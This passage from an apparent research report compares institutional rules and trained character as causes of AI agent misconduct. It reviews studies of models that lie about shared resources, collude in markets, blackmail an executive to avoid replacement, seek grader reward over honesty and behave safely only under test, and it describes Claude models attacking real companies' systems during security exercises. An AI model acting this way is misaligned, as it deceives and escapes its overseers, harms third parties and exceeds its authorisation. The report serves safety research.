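in that round. In the version with equals, everyone may take up to $30 at the same time. A boss has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the final version, the king tells the others how large the pool is and may lie. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

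| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Concentrated power was disastrous for most models, but greed alone doesn't explain why. A king who takes the whole pool in the first round gets $40 and ends the game. If nobody took anything, the king would get $30 a round, or $360 over 12 rounds. Even a completely selfish king should therefore preserve the pool until the last round and then empty it.

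GPT-4o did roughly that. As king it took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, so its good record could reflect either patient selfishness or kindness. GPT-4o mini took 96 percent of what the others had left and ended the game in the first round. Yet in a separate quiz, every model tested chose the more profitable long-term strategy at least 92 percent of the time. Like the overconfident president in the earlier example, GPT-4o mini had good reasons for restraint but didn't act on them. An observer who knew only the rules and assumed a competent ruler would have wrongly predicted restraint.

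The models also differed more as rulers than as equals. The standard deviation of the survival rates was 24 points among equals, 45 with a boss and 41 with a king. This fits the idea that character matters more when a ruler has more discretion, although each figure is based on only five runs.

Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names for two of the models to test whether a model might behave like a tyrant because it had learned to from stories about kings. The results hardly changed. GPT-4o mini still ruined the pool almost at once, and GPT-4o still preserved it. Kings who could lie about the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, including all 40 of GPT-4o's.

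### Fines, bans and who enforces them

The best evidence that rules can change agents' conduct comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI-run firms repeatedly decide how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could divide the market without communicating, each keeping to its cheaper good. Some pairs played without restrictions, some had a ban on collusion in their prompts, and others faced a program that monitored the market and issued warnings and fines.

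Collusion was severe in 50 percent of the 90 unrestricted runs, 44.4 percent of the runs with the written ban and 5.6 percent of the runs with sanctions. The ban's effect depended on the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for Grok 4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for GPT-5 mini. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

A fine deters collusion if

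pS ≥ gain

where p is the chance of a fine and S is its size. The study builds on an earlier experiment in which the price of each good was 100 − Q/2, with Q the total output, and the firms' costs were 40 and 50 per unit. With these numbers, each firm earns about 1,444 a round by competing and 1,800 by dividing the market perfectly, a gain of 356. The lowest fine takes 35 percent of the round's profit, or 630, so collusion stops paying once the chance of a fine exceeds 56 percent. The next fine takes 75 percent, which lowers the necessary chance to 26 percent. The program issued 427 fines in 90 runs, so many firms evidently changed course only after paying.

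The study measures how far the firms specialise, which does not always harm buyers. In the earlier experiment, firms often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. That would count as severe collusion in this study, but the price would be 57.5, lower than the 63.3 that two competing firms would charge, and each firm would earn slightly less than by competing. Profits fell under the sanctions, but the fines may have caused part of the fall.

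Firms under sanctions also received a new notice every round with their status and advice on how to restore it, while the written ban never changed. The reminders may have had their own effect. A group that received the notices without the fines would have shown how large that effect was.

Sanctions can also do damage if the agents have to pay for them. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds while growing numbers of programmed cheats joined the market. The table shows the honest agents' total welfare.

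| Mechanism | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades for both sides | 1,556 |
| Freedom to choose trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator, adapted from the market study | 1,288 |
| None, only communication | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that charges for complaints | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the middle of the ranking could easily change. A plausible explanation for the bottom of the ranking is that everyone benefits when a cheat suffers, but only the punisher bears the burden. Kaire's generals and ministers face the same problem when they consider removing a dictator. In Ng and Shen's market, agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and trade fell by more than three quarters. Contracts did better in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and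 colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four games with each of four kinds of mechanism. All six models acted selfishly when they played once without any mechanism, and contracts and mediators were the most effective remedies.

### Comparing rules with models

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) changed only the rules of exchange in a market with four buyers and four sellers. Together, they could gain up to 120 a round if the right ones traded. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches buyers with sellers, four models achieved 88.6 percent of these gains on average. When the program paired them at random to bargain, they achieved 56.4 percent. Part of this gap comes from how the program matched the agents, not from a change in how they behaved.

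For each study that reports results by both rule and model, the next table compares the gap between the highest and lowest average.

| Outcome | Gap between rules | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt runs, GPT-5 mini and Claude only | 36 points | 26 points |
| Corrupt runs, all six models | 18 points | 77 points |
| Survival of the shared pool | 77 points | 80 points |
| Gains from trade achieved | 32 points | 24 points |
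| Collusion, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

These figures don't give a general answer, because each researcher chose which rules and models to include. Adding a very corrupt model would widen the gap in the last column, and adding a very strict rule would widen the gap in the column beside it. The market study compared heavy fines with no restrictions, but used fairly similar commercial models.

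Averages also don't show how much the results depend on the combination of rule and model. In Chupilkin's results, the rule alone accounts for 32 percent of the variation, the model alone for 22 percent, and the pairing of the two, together with chance, for 46 percent. Gemini achieved all the possible gains in the call market but only 35 percent in a continuous auction, where agents arrive one at a time and can accept or post offers. Claude achieved 81 percent in the continuous auction and 33 percent in pairwise bargaining.

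### What rules cannot reach

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that rules cannot always secure every gain from cooperation. When contracts fail to distinguish all the situations that might matter, some loss of welfare remains that no common set of rules can remove.

An example, which is not theirs, shows how this can happen. An AI agent controls the gate of a dam. Half the time the farms below are dry, and opening the gate gives the farmers a payoff of 10 and the agent a payoff of −2. The other half of the time the farms are flooded, and opening the gate gives the farmers −10 and the agent −1. Only the agent can tell whether the farms are dry or flooded, and a court can see only whether the gate opened.

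A selfish agent paid more than 2 for opening the gate would open it in both floods and droughts. If paid less than 1, it would keep the gate shut in both, and if paid an amount in between, it would open the gate only in floods. Asking the agent to report the weather doesn't help, because it would give whichever report paid more. The best rule is to pay nothing and keep the gate shut, which gives up an average gain of 4. An agent that valued the farmers' welfare a little more than a fifth as much as its own would open the gate in droughts and keep it shut in floods without payment.

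The agent's private knowledge here, like a ruler's surplus, leaves room for character to matter. Huang and colleagues argue that agents who care about others' welfare can recover what rules lose. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, argue that well-meaning agents also need well-designed groups.

### Why a prompt does not test trained values

In most of these experiments, the prompt sets the agents' goals. A prompt is part of an agent's situation, like a job description, and a user can replace it in a moment, while the values a model has learned remain when the prompt changes.

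The written ban on collusion therefore provides little evidence about values. The firms were told to maximise profit and not to collude, and the experiment showed which instruction had more influence. A model trained on thousands of examples to avoid collusion might have behaved differently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn against confusing their ban with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. Yet they present their results as support for designing institutions instead of shaping agents' preferences. No version of the experiment changed what the models had learned, so the results can't show which approach works better.

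Selfish behaviour is ambiguous for the same reason. Ng and Shen told their agents that they had no loyalty to anyone and no obligation to cooperate. An agent that cheats after that may be greedy, or it may be doing what it was told. Ng and Shen point out that even the caring agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments got their concern for the group from a prompt.

Learned tendencies are easier to see when different models receive the same prompt. In the Hierarchical Game, all the models were told to maximise their own earnings, but Claude and GPT-4o contributed from the start and Qwen did not. This difference must come from the models, though it might reflect how well they understood the game as much as what they valued. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' dispositions more directly. They found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams,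 one aligned agent could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone, so its learned values became part of the other agents' situation.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to infer why agents cooperate. Their agents earn credits to pay for their own upkeep and choose how to divide tasks and credits with another agent. In one version, future partners will learn what the agent chose. An agent that cooperates for the sake of its reputation should then become more generous, while one that cares about the other agent has no reason to change. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more when its choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous to almost everyone and hardly changed.

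This is better evidence of a disposition than generosity alone, but the disposition changed with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt described the task as a repeated evaluation scored by average credits, Claude favoured copies of itself. GPT-5.6 Sol was usually willing to be shut down to give 10,000 credits to its "continuation", but almost never to its "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder conclude that current models lack stable dispositions of this kind and that results from one setting may not predict behaviour in another.

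### What role-play can show

A model that takes bribes in a story might not take them if it controlled a real budget. It may have recognised a test, or included the bribes because a scandal suited a story about government. Even if it never mentions a test, it may still have recognised one. Perrault and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test or simulation in only 4 of 400 responses, even though some of the prompts told it that it was in one.

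However, a deployed agent also learns about its job by reading text, and it acts by producing text that software carries out. If the text in a real office resembled the text in the simulation, the agent might well behave the same way. Role-play is therefore most useful for finding out what a model can be led to do and which safeguards fail even in an easy test, and much less useful for estimating how often corruption would occur in a real ministry. The next section covers tests and incidents involving agents with access to realistic or real computer systems.

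A better experiment would use two versions of one model, trained to differ in how much they care about others but not in ability. Each version would govern the same simulated population with the same revenue and the same prompt, which would not tell it to be selfish. The researchers would then vary only the number of supporters it needed to stay in office, as Bausch did with human participants. None of the simulations above varies that number alone.

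Based on the earlier worked example, selectorate theory predicts that with a coalition of 4, outsiders would get 2 from the selfish version and up to 8.9 from the generous one. With a coalition of 20, they would get 10 from both. If the two versions treated outsiders equally badly when they needed few supporters, the trained difference in values would not have affected how they governed. If the selfish version neglected outsiders even when it needed many supporters, and lost office as a result, the incentives would have failed to change its behavior.

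Such a test would need far more runs than most of these studies had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between misconduct rates of 40 and 60 percent, researchers would need about 100 runs of each version under each rule. They should measure misconduct by recording where the money went in the accounts, so that the result doesn't depend on another model's reading of a transcript. Changing the number of supporters halfway through some runs would also show whether an agent adjusts at once or continues as before.

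## Training, situation and misconduct in single AI systems

Most of the simulations changed the rules but kept the models the same. However, reinforcement learning turns past rewards into lasting tendencies, so whether an AI system's behavior comes from incentives or values is partly a question of when the incentives applied.

Training incentives work by changing the model. Suppose a developer scores a coding model by whether its programs pass a set of tests. If the model sometimes passes by writing a program that merely recognises the tests, training will make that behaviour more common, whether or not the model represents the score.

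An incentive given to a model after training can affect its behavior only through tendencies the model already has. Suppose a company uses a trained model as a purchasing agent and tells it that a rival product will replace it unless costs fall. The threat does not change the model's parameters, so it matters only if training has left the agent with some tendency to respond to such threats.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

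During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that tries to do what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models to believe that graders and users have conflicting preferences. They started with versions of the o3 model that OpenAI had saved at several stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one programming style and users prefer its opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed.

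The measure of reward-seeking is

(how often a style appears when the grader prefers it) − (how often it appears when the user prefers it)

The documents covered only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate. The documents had to cover both parties because, in early trials with only one, models tended to infer that everybody else shared that party's taste, so a model that copied the grader's style might have been trying to please the user.

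The gap generally grew from the early to the late stages of the run, whether the grader's opponent was the user or OpenAI's leadership. It stayed fairly flat in documents where two other parties opposed each other.

Programming style has no moral weight, so the researchers repeated the test for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, according to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

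| Stage of training | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 24 percent | 40 percent |
| Late | 9 percent | 87 percent |

The supposed incentive had a larger effect on the model late in training than early. It changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the early version and by 78 points in the late one. It roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. Odds are easier to compare when rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. More training didn't simply make the model less honest, because after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one did.

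Incentives therefore predict the late version's conduct very well, but they do so because training had turned it into something like the ruler in selectorate theory, who does whatever brings a reward. Someone who knew what the grader wanted, but not which version was acting, could not predict how much the grader's wishes would affect its conduct. The incentive was also imaginary, since the documents were false. Like the overconfident president, the model acted on its own estimate of what would bring a reward.

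The prediction also fails if the model concludes that nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues point out that some models might seek approval only to protect a further goal, such as avoiding modification, and would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several closely related things a model might come to pursue, and that the risks depend on which one it pursues. A model that tried to stay in use, for example, would resemble the ruler in selectorate theory even more closely.

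Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please one particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. They also tried it on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and the gap was 33 points for the ordinary version and 86 for one that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. But the honesty result compares only two stages of a single run, and safety training might have changed it.

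In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model goes through, or on which tasks, rather than on the method itself.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

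Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how fast a trait spreads from how closely it goes with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of offspring. In a simple version, a share p of a model's answers has some trait, and training then favours answers in proportion to their reward. The share changes by

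p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)/r

where r₁ is the average reward of answers with the trait, r₀ the average of those without it, and r the average of all answers. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of answers flatter the user and score 0.6 on average, while the rest score 0.5. One round of training raises the share of flattering answers to about 11.8 percent. Flattery need not cause the higher score, because it may just be common in answers that are good for other reasons. But if no answer ever flatters, p is 0 and training has nothing to favour.

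Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

A toy calculation, made for this report, shows why varied training can lead to reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader wants. Suppose that training lasts 20 rounds and that a strategy's weight doubles whenever it succeeds. Reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of a narrow habit that suits one kind of task. If every round uses that kind of task, both strategies double 20 times and the habit remains a thousand times heavier. If the rounds are split equally among four kinds of task, each with its own narrow habit, each habit doubles only five times.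 Reward-seeking still doubles 20 times and ends up outweighing each habit by about 33 to 1. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

However, this reasoning applies to any general strategy, including sincerely trying to do what the user asked. Reward-seeking and sincerity earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, and there reward-seeking scores higher. Variety is therefore most dangerous when graders are easy to fool. If graders never made mistakes, training would not favour reward-seeking over sincerity, but it would not remove reward-seeking either.

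### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025, was the best-known early test of whether circumstances could push a model into serious misconduct. Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers adapted the scenario, and then in 12 percent of runs.

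The researchers also removed the models' apparent motives, which were the threat of replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. Blackmail then disappeared in many models and became very rare in the others. The difference between conditions was about as large as the difference between models, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. Models rarely resorted to blackmail unless they had both the tendency and a motive. Rubber profits and Leopold II's absolute power combined in much the same way in the Congo.

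Newer models mostly behave differently. By June 2026, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind were describing blackmail in this scenario as a trait that one version of Gemini had and other models lacked, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* Developers had trained that version only to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda traced the blackmail largely to the model that wrote the examples, known as the teacher. Having a different teacher answer a small set of the prompts removed the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out of training did not. A model can therefore acquire a tendency to blackmail without ever being rewarded for it. The low rates in other models are encouraging, but the scenario is now famous and some models may simply recognise it.

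### Attacks on real companies during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. At the time, it considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model misconduct. Anthropic revised that view in a September assessment, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in more depth.

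The set-up was partly to blame. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

It attributes the rest to two faults in the models: biased reasoning (explaining away signs that the surroundings were real) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

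To test that excuse, the investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after about 1 percent of its actions. The investigators then replayed parts of the episode with stronger signs that the target was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model was about as likely as before to go ahead. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the software by its original route.

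Reminding Mythos 5 which systems belonged to the exercise was also effective if the model had just read the reminder. It then stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. When the reminder came three steps earlier, the model stopped in 40 percent. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

These results show that Mythos 5's situation greatly affected its conduct, but they provide little evidence about incentives. The investigators changed what the model knew or had just read, without offering it a reward or threatening it with a penalty. An institutional explanation needs more than evidence that conduct varies with circumstances, because the circumstances that matter may not involve anyone's power to reward or punish.

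The models also differed widely. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The set-up was the same, so the gap must come from the models. The newer models always stated first, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent rate may not hold in real systems.

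Claude Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

The misconfiguration can't explain all of Mythos 5's misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model also took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

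Anthropic found no single root cause of the misconduct, and there is only weak evidence that it came from training that rewarded finishing tasks by any means. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which it should have done if the rewards had reinforced it.

### Evidence that trained character holds

Developers who rely on character argue that training can produce good conduct that lasts when circumstances change. The best recent evidence comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from fields including health, science and education. They then tested the results on more than 50 independent benchmarks,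 against a baseline that used the same amount of computing. Conduct improved on dozens of the benchmarks, and the gains extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

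Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make honesty depend on the grader's wishes, and it can improve conduct in unfamiliar settings. But a reward-seeker would also do well on most benchmarks if it could tell what they reward, and models are getting better at this. OpenAI researchers found that reasoning about what is rewarded increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. In the controlled experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, some models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests.

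Højmark and colleagues' method could help to settle this question. Researchers could take a model with this kind of beneficial training and teach one copy that graders reward honesty and another that graders reward deceit. Both copies should stay honest if the model has good character, but if it seeks reward they should diverge, as the copies of the late o3 version did.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security, and found no other case as severe as the four. This broader but weaker evidence suggests that Claude usually restrains itself. It is weaker because Claude may have suspected that it was being tested in many of the transcripts, and because most of them probably never gave it both access to someone else's system and a task that it could finish only by attacking that system.
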